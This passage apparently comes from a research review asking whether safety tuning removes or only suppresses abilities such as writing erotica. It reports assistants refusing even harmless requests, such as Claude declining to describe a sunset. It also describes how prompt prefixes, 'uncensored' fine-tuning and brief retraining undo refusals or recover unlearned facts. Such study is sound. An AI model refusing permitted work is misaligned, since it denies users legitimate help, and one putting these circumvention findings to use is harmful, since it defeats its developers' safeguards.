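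The researchers also used greedy decoding here, and counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". They then checked the replies by reading them. A phrase list can miss refusals in unusual wording, and base models' wording is less predictable than chat models', so 48 per cent may be too low. Others had already seen refusals from the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 1 7B. *SafeEvo* (2026) has since reported refusal rates of 15 to 48 per cent for models with no training after pretraining.

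At least some refusal begins in pretraining, and tuning makes it more frequent. This is evidence against the idea that a base model does whatever it is asked until safety training stops it. But refusal depends on context as much as toxicity does. The researchers placed each instruction in a dialogue that labelled one speaker as the user and the other as the assistant, and a model trained on text about assistants may well predict that an assistant would decline. One commentator on the results pointed out that the same model would probably predict that a henchman would refuse less often.

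Pythia 12B, a base model whose training text is public, shows most clearly how much refusal rates depend on the prompt. In a later test with the same bare frame, it refused only 13 per cent of harmful requests, and much of what it wrote was nonsense. When two added sentences described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, Pythia refused all of them. Many of these were what the researchers call incompetent refusals, in which the model claims not to understand the request or not to know how to fulfil it. Neither rate can therefore be treated as Pythia's default.

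Small changes to the start of a reply can have large effects on what a base model writes next. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tests Olmo-3-7B, a recent base model, on 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sound similar. When the reply started with an apology, the model refused requests of both kinds, including a harmless one about stopping a computer program. When the reply started with a different word, the model gave harmful replies to 42.4 per cent of the unsafe requests, but the rate was only 0.2 per cent when a line break came before that word.

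The 2024 researchers also searched their three models for a refusal direction, meaning a direction in a model's internal activations whose strength tracks whether the model refuses. In Qwen and Gemma, the direction that controlled refusal in the chat model also controlled it in the base model, so tuning seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism. In LLaMA 1 7B, the direction could still produce refusals in the base model, but the base model's ordinary refusals did not appear to depend on it alone. Those refusals were also short and blunt, while the chat version gave long moral explanations. The researchers concluded that tuning may have changed this model more deeply, but they noted that LLaMA 1 was a weaker model and sometimes just repeated the instruction.

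None of these results measures refusals of sexual requests separately. The 48 per cent is an average over many kinds of harmful instructions. If ten of the hundred instructions were sexual, a model that refused 48 overall could have refused all ten or none. The other refusal rates also pool different harms, and how often a model refuses to give instructions for a crime is a poor guide to how often it refuses to write lawful erotica. The results show that a base model can refuse some requests without any tuning, but not how often it refuses sexual ones.

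A model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it. Gemma 2 9B appears in both sets of tests. If HAVOC used its base version, the same network that often declines harmful requests when responding as an assistant is also one of a group of models that mostly continued harmful sexual passages with more harmful content. HAVOC reports that leak rates were fairly similar across models.

### Chatbot text in the training data

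Critics of the 2024 results questioned whether the models were really base models. All of them were trained to predict the next token, but perhaps not only on text that people had written on the web. According to Alibaba's report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, the company used earlier Qwen models to help filter and write Qwen2's pretraining data, which included instructions with model answers. The critics suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances". If a developer removes most texts in which someone complies with a harmful request, a model trained on the rest will give refusals a higher probability.

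The training data may also be contaminated. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people posted its replies online, including refusals, and later web crawls collected them. A model trained on such a crawl could pick up ChatGPT's manner of refusing without anyone intending it. The refusals from Qwen and Gemma did read much like a chat model's.

LLaMA 1 is the main evidence that filtering and ChatGPT don't explain all refusals by base models. It refused about half of the harmful requests, even though its web text predates ChatGPT and its other sources, less than a tenth of the mixture, are unlikely to contain such refusals. One of the critics withdrew part of the objection because of this result. A simpler explanation for these refusals is that people on the internet often write that they are sorry, can't help or don't know how. That would account for the short and incompetent refusals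 of LLaMA 1 and Pythia, but not the moralising ones.

The two sides may both be right about different models. Results from LLaMA 1 and Pythia suggest that ordinary human text is enough to produce some refusals, while chatbot text and filtering may explain why newer base models refuse more fluently. The researchers acknowledged that they knew too little about how Qwen and Gemma were trained, and advised against relying heavily on the exact rates. The comparison cannot separate the causes because the three models differ in size, age, data and prompt format.

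Some developers now deliberately add refusals to pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a dataset made from web pages that a classifier rated as seriously harmful. A language model rewrote each page as a dialogue in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. The researchers often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations so the model would not tie refusal to a single format. Training of this kind can make a base model safer before any tuning. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding passages of safety reflection to pretraining cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 9.89 per cent to 2.92 or 1.01 per cent, depending on the variant.

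A model trained in this way is still a base model by definition, because its only training was next-token prediction. But its behaviour no longer shows what a language model does before anyone tries to make it safe. If it refused a sexual request, the refusal might come from its developer's choices as directly as a tuned model's refusal would.

### Whether current base models still resemble the web

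Recent samples suggest that base models now write a mixture of web text and text closer to an assistant's output. In tests of Olmo-3-7B, certain short openings led the base model to reason about a request before answering it. It planned an explanation for a harmless programming question and described an unsafe request as "a serious and illegal question". This text resembles the written-out reasoning of tuned models and would be unusual on an ordinary web page.

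*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) used the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to write stories and explanations on 90 topics. The prompts put each task in a simple instruction-and-answer format. Gemma produced degenerate text, such as endless repetition or almost nothing, on 2.1 per cent of the prompts, and Llama on 8.1 per cent. These are low failure rates for models not tuned as assistants. The models did not always stop when the answer was complete, and sometimes invented another instruction and answered that too, as one would expect from a model that treats the format as a document to continue.

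Near-empty prompts come closest to testing what models write when nobody suggests a subject. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) used them to compare several model families. GPT-OSS wrote about programming 27.1 per cent of the time and mathematics 24.6 per cent. Llama's most frequent category was literary text, at 9.1 per cent. DeepSeek often wrote about religion, and Qwen often wrote multiple-choice questions. Many outputs broke down into repetition, and Llama's repetitive text included URLs of personal Facebook and Instagram pages.

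These habits do not look like a random sample of the web, where programming and mathematics make up far less than half of pages. But GPT-OSS is a tuned model, so the figures can't be taken to describe base models. None of the favourite subjects that Kwon and Zou highlight is sexual, which makes a strong spontaneous tendency towards explicit writing less likely in these model families. However, a rate of 1 or 2 per cent would not appear in a list of favourites, and Llama's literary text could include some romance.

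None of these recent studies counts explicit material in samples from a base model, though doing so would not be especially difficult. Researchers could take a base model with public training data, draw several thousand random openings from that data, sample several continuations of each and have people grade them for explicitness. They would need to report results separately for ordinary prose, discussions of sex, erotic fiction and direct requests, because a single figure would again depend on the mix of openings. They could also repeat the test on a model whose developers had added no dialogues or refusals to its pretraining data. Comparing the two models would show how much of the result came from the web and how much from choices developers made before tuning.

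## How released tuned models behave

Some developers publish a base model together with the assistant they made from it. Anyone can download both and give them the same prompts, so differences between their outputs should show the effects of tuning. The most useful comparisons measure hateful language and creative range, not sexual writing. Studies of sexual requests have mostly tested commercial assistants, whose base versions aren't public.

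### Toxicity before and after tuning

*The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) compared four base models from Meta and Google with the developers' own tuned versions. Each model received 2,400 prompts: 1,000 random openings from Gehman and colleagues' collection, 1,000 openings from the same collection with high scores for severe toxicity, and 400 prompts about race, gender, age and religion. The models wrote up to 50 tokens per prompt with greedy decoding, and a classifier scored the results.

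The classifier looks for abusive speech against groups, so this experiment does not measure sexual content at all.

The researchers then trained each tuned model a little further on Dolly, a public set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers that contains no deliberately toxic text. They included two Microsoft models in this experiment, although Microsoft had not released their base versions. The table shows the percentage of outputs that the classifier marked as toxic.

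| Model | Base | Developer's tuned version | After further training on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Phi-3 mini | not released | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | not released | 3.9 | 6.4 |

The developers' tuning lowered the rate of toxic outputs in all four pairs, by about a third in Llama 2 and by nine-tenths in Gemma 2 2B. Most of the reduction was on the severely toxic openings, which accounted for two-thirds to three-quarters of the base models' toxic outputs. On the random openings, the base models wrote toxic text only 1.3 to 2.2 per cent of the time, so there was little for tuning to reduce. Llama 2's rate on those openings rose slightly after tuning, from 2.2 to 2.8 per cent, but a change of six outputs in a thousand could easily be chance.

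Training on Dolly raised the rate in five of the six models. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the models may lose the effects of the developer's tuning, in which case each model's rate should drift back towards that of its base model. Alternatively, they suggest, the models may all learn from the new data, in which case their rates should converge whatever the models' origins.

Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 2B ended close to their base rates, as the first explanation predicts. But Gemma 2B went well past its base rate, and Llama 2 did not move back towards its own. The six rates were also closer together after the extra training (5.8 to 8.8 per cent) than before it (0.6 to 6.3), which fits the second explanation better. Results from six small models can't settle which explanation is right, but they do show that a rise in toxicity after harmless training isn't necessarily the base model's behaviour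 coming back.

Hawkins and colleagues also tested twelve versions that other people had trained further and published online. A version of Gemma 2B for customer support had a rate of 2.4 per cent, about twice that of the model it came from. On the severely toxic openings, Llama 3.1's rate fell from 7.2 to 5.7 per cent in a version meant to improve its German and rose to 10.2 per cent in a version for Chinese. None of the people who published these models had reported a safety evaluation, so a user would have had no warning of either change.

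Two of the twelve were "uncensored" versions, which their makers had trained to refuse less. The uncensored Llama 2 wrote toxic text 10.0 per cent of the time, slightly more than its base model. The uncensored Gemma 2 2B did so 0.8 per cent of the time, against 6.6 per cent for its base model. If refusals alone had kept Gemma's toxicity down, training them away should have brought its rate much closer to the base model's. Perhaps the tuned model had also learned to respond to an unfinished offensive sentence in some way other than completing it. The evidence is weak, because the two makers probably used different data and methods, and the documentation doesn't give enough detail to compare them.

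### Does tuning make writing narrower?

Tuning can also change what a model writes when it doesn't refuse. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions, at two sizes. Meta made one version, and the other three came from successive stages of Tulu, an open tuning recipe. All the tasks rewarded unpredictability, and none involved sex.

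In the simplest task, each model repeatedly picked a random whole number from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The tuned models chose 7 far too often, and Meta's version chose it most of the time. The base model also favoured 7, but only mildly, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing bias. In rock-paper-scissors, the models played against a program that could read the probability of each move. The larger base model's loss rate was 15 percentage points higher than its win rate. For Meta's tuned version of the same size, the gap was 50 points.

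The last task is closer to erotica because it involves writing. The larger models wrote four-line poems on four everyday subjects. For each subject, people ranked five poems from the base model and five from each of two tuned models by comparing them in pairs. For every subject, the poem ranked most original came from the base model, and the one ranked most pleasant came from a tuned model. The judges' overall preference also correlated more with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) than with originality (−0.08). Since developers often tune models on people's preferences, this may explain why tuned models' poems are pleasant and a bit predictable.

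West and Potts conclude that tuning erodes capabilities, but on the definitions used here, their results show a change in propensity, and only some suggest a loss of capability. When they asked for ten numbers at once, the three larger Tulu models spread their choices more evenly than the base model did, so changing the request removed much of the preference for 7. But the tuned models did this mainly by avoiding repeats, which a truly random sequence contains, so they had not recovered the ability to choose at random.

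The poems are less informative about what the tuned models can do. Every poem came from one plain request, and West and Potts didn't test whether other prompts or a little retraining would get more original work from the models.

If the same thing happens with explicit scenes, a tuned model that agrees to write one may make it milder and more conventional than its base model would. Tuning would then have done more than suppress the behaviour, although a milder scene could also be a partial refusal.

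### Four assistants and twenty requests

In April and May 2025, Lai gave the twenty graded role-play requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In most of the published examples, the user asks the assistant to play their girlfriend. The examples range from descriptions of a sunset or a date to requests for graphic sex.

Claude refused all twenty requests in nearly the same words and offered to help with other creative writing. It refused even the sunset request, although there is no reason to doubt that it could describe one. The refusals may reveal little about how Claude treats sexual fiction, because it said it would not take part in romantic scenarios, and writing a love scene for a novelist is a different task.

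GPT-4o became restrictive more gradually. It wrote detailed romantic scenes for mild requests, but as the requests became more explicit, it politely refused and offered to write something tamer. Gemini wrote freely at the two milder levels, gave mixed responses at the third and refused all five graphic requests. Its reply to the sixth prompt, which was only mildly suggestive, scored 4, the mark for direct or strongly implied sexual activity. Gemini could therefore write about sex, even though it refused later requests, but this reply may not have been explicit, since a score of 4 includes activity that is only implied.

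DeepSeek was the least consistent. Some of its replies contained a promise to keep things respectful and then a description of intimate touching, which Lai calls "performative refusal". A grader who looked only for stock refusal phrases would misclassify such replies.

Lai's treatment of DeepSeek is also inconsistent. The paper presents the reply to the eleventh prompt as an example of explicit engagement but scores it 1, the mark for a polite refusal. It also quotes two replies to the thirteenth prompt, one a flat refusal and the other suggestive. If Lai ran that prompt more than once, DeepSeek's replies may vary between samples, and a single score per prompt would hide that variation.

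The study is small, but it shows that assistants released at about the same time had very different boundaries. On the sixth prompt, Claude scored 0, GPT-4o scored 1, and Gemini and DeepSeek both scored 4.

### Talking about sex and writing about it

An assistant that won't write erotica may still discuss books that contain it. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six assistants 17 kinds of question about each book in two groups. One group was about 200 books that people had tried to remove from American schools and libraries, including *Fifty Shades of Grey* and *Lolita*, and the other was about 200 similar books with no such history. Of the 40,800 answers collected in February 2026, only 30 (0.07 per cent) were refusals.

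The assistants added warnings more often than they refused. Cautionary language such as "mature content" appeared in 44.6 per cent of answers about restricted books and 33.3 per cent of answers about other books. Mentions of sexual content appeared in 87.5 and 44.5 per cent respectively. Yu and colleagues don't break down refusals by the reason a book was challenged, but sexual content was the main reason for 40 per cent of the restricted books. Even if all 30 refusals had concerned those books, the refusal rate for them would have been under 0.4 per cent.

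Yu and colleagues also argue that assistants exaggerate how sexual the restricted books are, since by their estimate only about 65 per cent contain sexual content. But by the same estimates, the answers understate the difference between restricted and unrestricted books. Yu and colleagues estimate that 5 per cent of the unrestricted books have sexual content, which makes the gap 60 percentage points, while the gap in the answers was 43. The keyword search may also have counted answers that mention sexual content only to say that a book has none.

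Almost none of this evidence tests the ability to write explicit scenes. One of the 17 questions asked for a book's most controversial or explicit scenes, but an assistant can answer it with a summary. The results do rule out the idea that safety training makes tuned assistants avoid the whole subject of sex.

Refusal rates for sexual crimes are also a poor guide to how models handle requests for lawful erotica. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, reports that a group of models refused 92 per cent of requests in the study's category of sex-related crimes.

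### An informal test of fiction

Among newer tests, the closest to erotica is *NSFW Model Testing Details* by Novelcrafter, a company that makes software for novelists. In June 2026, Novelcrafter had seven models write scenes for small novels it had invented, with characters and settings. It used its software's ordinary prompt, with no wording meant to get around a model's restrictions. The low grade of sexual scene mentions sex without detail, and the medium grade describes sexual acts in detail but not graphically. Novelcrafter also defines a high, graphic grade but gives no results for it, so the test doesn't cover explicit material in the strict sense.

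| Model | Low | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Needed guidance | Wrote the scene |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Needed guidance | Avoided it |
| DeepSeek 4 Flash | Wrote the scene | Needed guidance |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Wrote the scene | Blocked or refused |
| GPT-5.5 | Avoided it | Avoided it |
| Grok 4.3 | Avoided it | Avoided it |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | Wrote the scene | Needed guidance |

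"Needed guidance" means that the model's first reply was partial or cautious, but it finished the scene when given more context or a reworded prompt. This grade is the most useful evidence on suppression because it shows that the model could write the scene even though its first reply did not. At the medium level, DeepSeek and Mistral received this grade.

These are one company's judgements, with a single grade for each model and level, and some look odd. For example, Claude Opus needed guidance to write the milder scene but not the more detailed one, which might be chance.

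The test's other categories help show whether a model avoided sexual content specifically. GPT-5.5 readily wrote verbal abuse, racist jokes and violent scenes but avoided sex even at the low level. This avoidance was therefore limited to sexual content, and a general measure of harmful writing would have missed it. xAI's Grok avoided or shortened scenes in nearly every category, and Novelcrafter found its prose poor throughout, so its failure to write sexual scenes may have had little to do with their sexual content.

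### OpenAI's changing rules

A change in a company's rules on adult content could work as a natural experiment. If a product began to write erotica as soon as its developer allowed it, and the underlying model stayed the same, the model must already have had the capability. OpenAI has changed its position several times since 2024.

In May 2024 OpenAI published the Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. One of its rules was not to respond with "not safe for work" content. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* quotes the definition, which covered anything unsuitable for a conversation in a professional setting and gave erotica as an example.

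OpenAI relaxed this rule in February 2025 (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). The new wording still prohibited the assistant from generating erotica, but made an exception for "scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts" where such content is appropriate. In the OpenAI user forum thread *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*, one user hoped that ChatGPT could now write erotica, while others thought the same sentence still ruled this out. Fortune (2025) described the change as permission for written erotica in appropriate contexts.

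Two or three months later, GPT-4o still declined the more explicit requests in Lai's test. These refusals may not conflict with the new rule, because role play with the user as a sexual partner may not count as a creative context. Alternatively, the model's training may have lagged behind the rule. Another forum thread, a complaint from late 2025, is titled *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*. Published rules describe what a company intends, so they may not match how its product behaves.

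In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, according to PurePC's *Nowa polityka OpenAI. ChatGPT będzie mógł generować treści erotyczne*. He also said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about users' mental health. By December OpenAI had moved the target to the first quarter of 2026. *OpenAI May Roll Out ChatGPT Adult Mode In 2026* (Divya, 2025) described a mode that would be off by default and rely on software that estimates a user's age.

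OpenAI did not launch the erotic chatbot it had planned. Telepolis' *ChatGPT dla dorosłych ze szczegółami. Część osób będzie zawiedziona* reported that the age-checking software had at one point misclassified about 12 per cent of people, and that OpenAI's advisers feared unhealthy emotional attachment. OpenAI also had to find a way to allow erotica while blocking sexual violence and anything involving minors. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that the company put the plan on hold indefinitely in March 2026. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) adds that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats before deciding. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that there was still no launch date and that ChatGPT's restrictions on erotica remained in force.

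The reported obstacles did not include the model being unable to write erotica. Altman also originally planned to launch only about two months after the announcement, which suggests that OpenAI did not expect to teach the skill from scratch. This is only weak evidence that the capability had survived tuning, because two months is long enough to retrain a model. The episode failed as a natural experiment because OpenAI never released the product.

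### xAI's more permissive products

xAI took a looser approach with its chatbot, Grok. Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, contrasts OpenAI's caution with Grok's "Spicy mode" and weaker restrictions. Divya likewise lists erotic-style conversation among the features that Grok already offered in late 2025. xAI then came under heavy pressure after people used Grok to make undressing images of others, including minors. Some regions banned the product, and by March 2026 the controversy had forced xAI to make changes.

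That scandal concerned images, many of them unlawful or made without consent, so it is not evidence about written erotica about adults or how xAI treats it in late 2026. The Novelcrafter results are a reason for some caution about Grok's reputation, since in June Grok 4.3 avoided both levels of sexual scene while DeepSeek and Mistral wrote them. But Novelcrafter used its own prompt, and the Grok app may behave quite differently.

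### What a product's behaviour can hide

A commercial assistant is a model with other software around it. The company usually adds instructions that the user doesn't see, known as a system prompt, and it may run one filter on the user's request and another on the reply. If $a$ is the chance that a sexual request passes the first filter, $m$ the chance that the model then writes something explicit under its instructions, and $b$ the chance that the reply passes the second filter, the user sees explicit text with probability

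$$P = a\,m\,b$$

Suppose that one company's model writes explicit text in response to 80 per cent of sexual requests, but the product has two filters, each of which lets through only a tenth of what it checks. Users would see explicit text in response to 0.8 per cent of sexual requests. Another company uses no filters, and its model complies with 0.8 per cent of such requests. The two products would show users explicit text equally often, although the first model complies a hundred times as often as the second. Someone who tested only the products might attribute the first product's low rate to safety training when its filters were responsible.

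Novelcrafter's "Moderated/Refusal" grade covers both requests that a filter blocked before they reached the model and requests that the model refused. Gemini 3.5 Flash received this grade for the medium sexual scene, but the grade alone doesn't show whether Google's tuning contributed to the result.

A system prompt can make a model more or less likely to produce explicit content without changing its weights. This is harder to detect than a filter that blocks a request outright, because the reply still reads like the model's default behaviour. The user's account may matter as well. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in August for users it identifies as aged 13 to 17, with tighter limits on explicit sexual content. Elgan takes this as proof that OpenAI can switch such features off at will. OpenAI may apply the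 limits through instructions and filters around one model, or it may give teenagers a model with different training, and users couldn't tell which.

Companies also replace the models behind their products. ChatGPT moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 between the rule change of February 2025 and Altman's announcement that October. If ChatGPT had begun to write erotica that winter, the cause might have been the new policy, the new model or both. The same uncertainty affects any permissive release. A company can make a product more explicit by loosening the instructions on an existing model, which would reveal a capability that tuning had left in place. It can also train the model on erotica, in which case the product would write explicit scenes even if earlier tuning had removed the ability.

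Researchers can avoid most of these problems by using models whose weights are public. Hawkins and colleagues ran such models themselves, without any company's filters or hidden instructions, so the differences they measured reflect the weights. The same approach would work for sexual content. A researcher could give Lai's graded requests to a tuned open model, give the same story openings to that model and its base version, and have people rate how explicit the responses are. If the tuned model refused the requests but continued the openings as explicitly as its base model, the natural conclusion would be that tuning had suppressed the behaviour rather than removed it.

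## How quickly a trained-away behaviour returns

If a model refuses every sexual request, its replies can't show whether it could still write an explicit scene. Researchers can test for the ability by training the model further on the behaviour it seems to have lost and measuring how much training it needs before the behaviour returns. If it needs far less than a model that never had the behaviour, the ability was probably still there.

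### The savings test

The measure comes from the psychology of memory. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus described how people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, an effect known as savings. As a fraction, it is

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{steps to regain}}{\text{steps to learn afresh}}$$

where a step is one update to the model's weights. Savings near 1 mean that the behaviour returns almost at once, as it should after mere suppression. Savings near 0 indicate removal.

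The same relearning time can give very different savings, depending on how many steps the comparison model needs. Suppose a safety-tuned model reaches a set standard of explicit writing after 200 steps. If a similar model that never saw explicit text needs 1,000 steps, savings are 0.8, and most of the ability survived tuning. If that model needs only 250 steps, savings are 0.2, and the tuned model's quick return mostly reflects how easy the genre is to learn. A network with random weights might need 500,000 steps because it would have to learn English too. Savings would then be 0.9996, but they would be almost no evidence that explicit writing ability survived.

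Researchers do not agree on what to compare relearning with. According to *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), some studies use the learner's own earlier progress, some use the learning of alternative associations, and others use models that were never exposed to the material. Savings figures from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognition models to transcribe German and then switched them abruptly to French, to imitate children who lose their first language after an international adoption. Within 4,000 steps, the models' accuracy on German fell to 25.9 per cent, about what they scored when the audio was shuffled. When later retrained on German, the models reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than models that had learned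 only French, and in 12.8 per cent fewer than models that had learned English before French.

Those two figures imply that learning English first saved less than 2 per cent of the steps, so nearly all the advantage came from the earlier German training. But relearning German still took about 86 per cent as many steps as learning it afresh, which is much closer to what removal would produce than to what suppression would. Any saving shows that a trace of the earlier learning remains, but that trace can be far smaller than the original ability.

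### Counting letters

Jain and colleagues tested the wrapper account on tasks simple enough for them to know what each network could do. They built some networks with Tracr, a tool that converts a short program directly into a network's weights. One program counted how often the letter *a* occurred in a string, so the network had that ability by construction. They trained other networks, with about three million weights each, on strings from an artificial grammar. Labels in front of each string specified what to count or locate. They had generated all the training examples and could check every answer against the true count.

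They then fine-tuned the networks to count *b* instead. In some versions, every string used for tuning contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a network could succeed with a wrapper that added one to its count of *a*s. When the original training had rarely included counting *b*s, the tuned networks did well only on strings where this shortcut worked. They also did badly at counting *a*s, as if they had forgotten how. But when tuning had changed the weights only slightly, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability, and a simple classifier could still read the number of *a*s from the network's internal activity.

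Retraining gave similar results. The comparison networks had learned to count *b*s and nothing else of the kind, so they knew how to count but had never counted *a*s. They needed about 4,500 steps to count *a*s perfectly, and managed it only at the higher of two learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights). The fine-tuned networks recovered faster:

- If the original training had often included *b*s, they did well again after 100 to 1,000 steps, which makes savings of roughly 78 to 98 per cent.
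- If it had rarely included *b*s, they needed about 3,000 steps, for savings of about 33 per cent.

Safety training is often meant to remove an ability, but none of this tuning was. Jain and colleagues therefore also trained networks to give a wrong answer, reporting the number of *b*s when asked for *a*s. Retraining restored the correct answers about as quickly as before. In another variation, they tuned networks on only one of three labels for the same counting task. The networks stopped counting *a*s under that label but, if *b*s had been common enough in the original training, still counted *a*s perfectly under the other two. This resembles a tuned assistant that refuses one wording of a request and accepts another.

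Some of the study's results do not fit the wrapper account. The compiled network that was tuned at a very high learning rate did not regain its ability to count *a*s. In a second compiled task, finding the fifth-largest letter in a string, tuning at the three highest of four learning rates damaged the sorting step needed for the answer. Compiled networks may be unusually fragile, because most of their weights are zero and training them is unstable. Even so, fine-tuning can destroy an ability if it changes the weights enough. Jain and colleagues limit their conclusion to fine-tuning with learning rates well below those of pretraining, which is the usual practice.

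### Stories with a twist

Jain and colleagues ran a more realistic test on models that wrote short children's stories. The training stories came with labels for features such as dialogue, a bad ending or a twist. After pretraining, the researchers tried three ways of teaching the models not to write twists. The first was to train only on stories without a twist. The second was to falsely label stories with foreshadowing as having a twist. The third was to pair requests for a twist with stories that had none, which taught the model to ignore the request.

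They then retrained the models on stories with twists. For comparison, they gave the same training to a model whose pretraining data contained no twists. The table shows what percentage of the models' stories had a twist during this training, for the versions tuned at the higher learning rate.

| Model | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on stories without twists | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
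| Same, with false twist labels | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
| Same, with twist requests ignored | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Never saw twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The third model is the fairest match for the comparison model, because both started at 12 per cent. The third model passed 50 per cent within 30 steps, while the comparison model, which had never seen a twist, was still below 50 per cent after 300. The third model therefore needed at least 90 per cent fewer steps to reach that level. By 3,000 steps the comparison model wrote as many twists as the others, although it never became as good at predicting the text of stories with twists.

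The percentages are noisy. Nearly all are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests each is based on about 16 stories, and one model went from 88 to 50 per cent and back up to 75. The classifier that detected twists was right 92 per cent of the time, so some of the twists it found at the start may be errors. The pattern is still unlikely to be due to chance, because all six tuned models (three at each learning rate) were ahead of the comparison model after both 30 and 300 steps.

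Toy tasks are informative because researchers control the network's whole training history. They can choose what it learns, check that it learned it, and train a second network without it. Nobody outside a large company can do this with a commercial assistant. But the answer to a counting task is either right or wrong, while an explicit scene can be competent, clumsy or half evasive. Jain and colleagues also designed some of the tuning data to reward a shortcut, and the networks learned it. Safety training may leave less room for a shortcut, since it often uses human preferences over many kinds of request. The twist experiment is closer to explicit writing because both involve a recognisable kind of story content, but it included no sexual text.

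### Resistance to alignment

If wrappers are common, there should be a reason why training favours them. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation based on the sizes of the datasets. The argument begins with the equivalence of prediction and compression. A program can use a language model to compress text, storing a text to which the model assigns probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well.

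Ji and colleagues then imagine one model of limited size that has to compress the pretraining data and the alignment data together. Each dataset influences the model's probabilities in proportion to its size, and the pretraining data is far larger. Now add a small amount of new data of a different kind. The model fits both older datasets less well, but the damage is unequal. If $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the sizes of the pretraining and alignment datasets, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes in the model's distance from each, then, up to a constant factor,

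$$N_1\,\Delta_1 \approx N_2\,\Delta_2$$

If a model's pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as its alignment data, new training moves the model about 10,000 times as far from what it learned in alignment as from what it learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues call this property elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the stiffer one less.

The argument does not quite establish a return to pretraining. In the theorem, the model moves away from both datasets, though much faster from the smaller one. The theorem also assumes the model trained on all the data at once, whereas developers train in stages, and a neural network often forgets early material when it trains on something new. Plantinga and colleagues' models lost nearly all their German this way. Ji and colleagues say the main weakness is a different one, an assumption about how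 probability is spread over possible texts.

They also ran two kinds of experiment. In the first, they saved three versions of a model at successive points in fine-tuning and had each version answer test prompts. They then trained later versions on earlier versions' answers, and earlier versions on later versions' answers. Training on the earlier versions' answers gave a lower training loss (prediction error) in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of versions. The margins ranged from tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721) to large (0.2268 against 0.3229). The lower loss might mean that the model tends to return towards its earlier state, but it might also mean that the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers.

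In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on a smaller number of negative ones. The models with more positive training wrote more positively at first, but their scores dropped faster once the negative training began, and then levelled off. Scores also dropped faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The same pattern appeared in a general safety score. Other researchers have often found that a short period of further training undoes refusals in safety-tuned models.

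Ji and colleagues explain the fast drop in scores as a rebound towards pretraining, and the levelling off as a sign that the model has nearly returned to its pretrained state. But they trained the models on negative reviews, which also taught them to be negative. The models with the most positive training ended up the most negative. If all of them had simply returned to the same base model, their scores should have converged instead of crossing. Hawkins and colleagues' toxicity results also leave it unclear whether models return to their old behaviour or learn from the new data.

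Neither experiment measured sexual content. Even if elasticity fully applies to it, a model that returned to its pretraining distribution would behave like a base model, which rarely writes anything sexual after a neutral opening. Elasticity would therefore support the claim that the capability survives safety training, but not the claim that the training hides a default tendency to write explicit content.

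### Relearning after unlearning

Unlearning methods are aimed more directly than safety training at deleting what a model has learned, so they are a useful test of whether training can do this. Deeb and Roger object to measuring relearning time in unlearning research because there is usually no reliable baseline. Without one, the number of retraining steps doesn't show whether the information was hidden or removed. They avoid this problem by retraining a model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on other forgotten facts unrelated to those.

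Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods, mainly to Llama 3 8B, and tested facts such as the years of major twentieth-century events. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, retraining brought accuracy back to at least 88 per cent of what the original model scored after the same retraining. Even when they applied one method so strongly that accuracy on questions the model was supposed to keep answering fell to 25 per cent, the level of guessing, retraining still recovered most of the dates.

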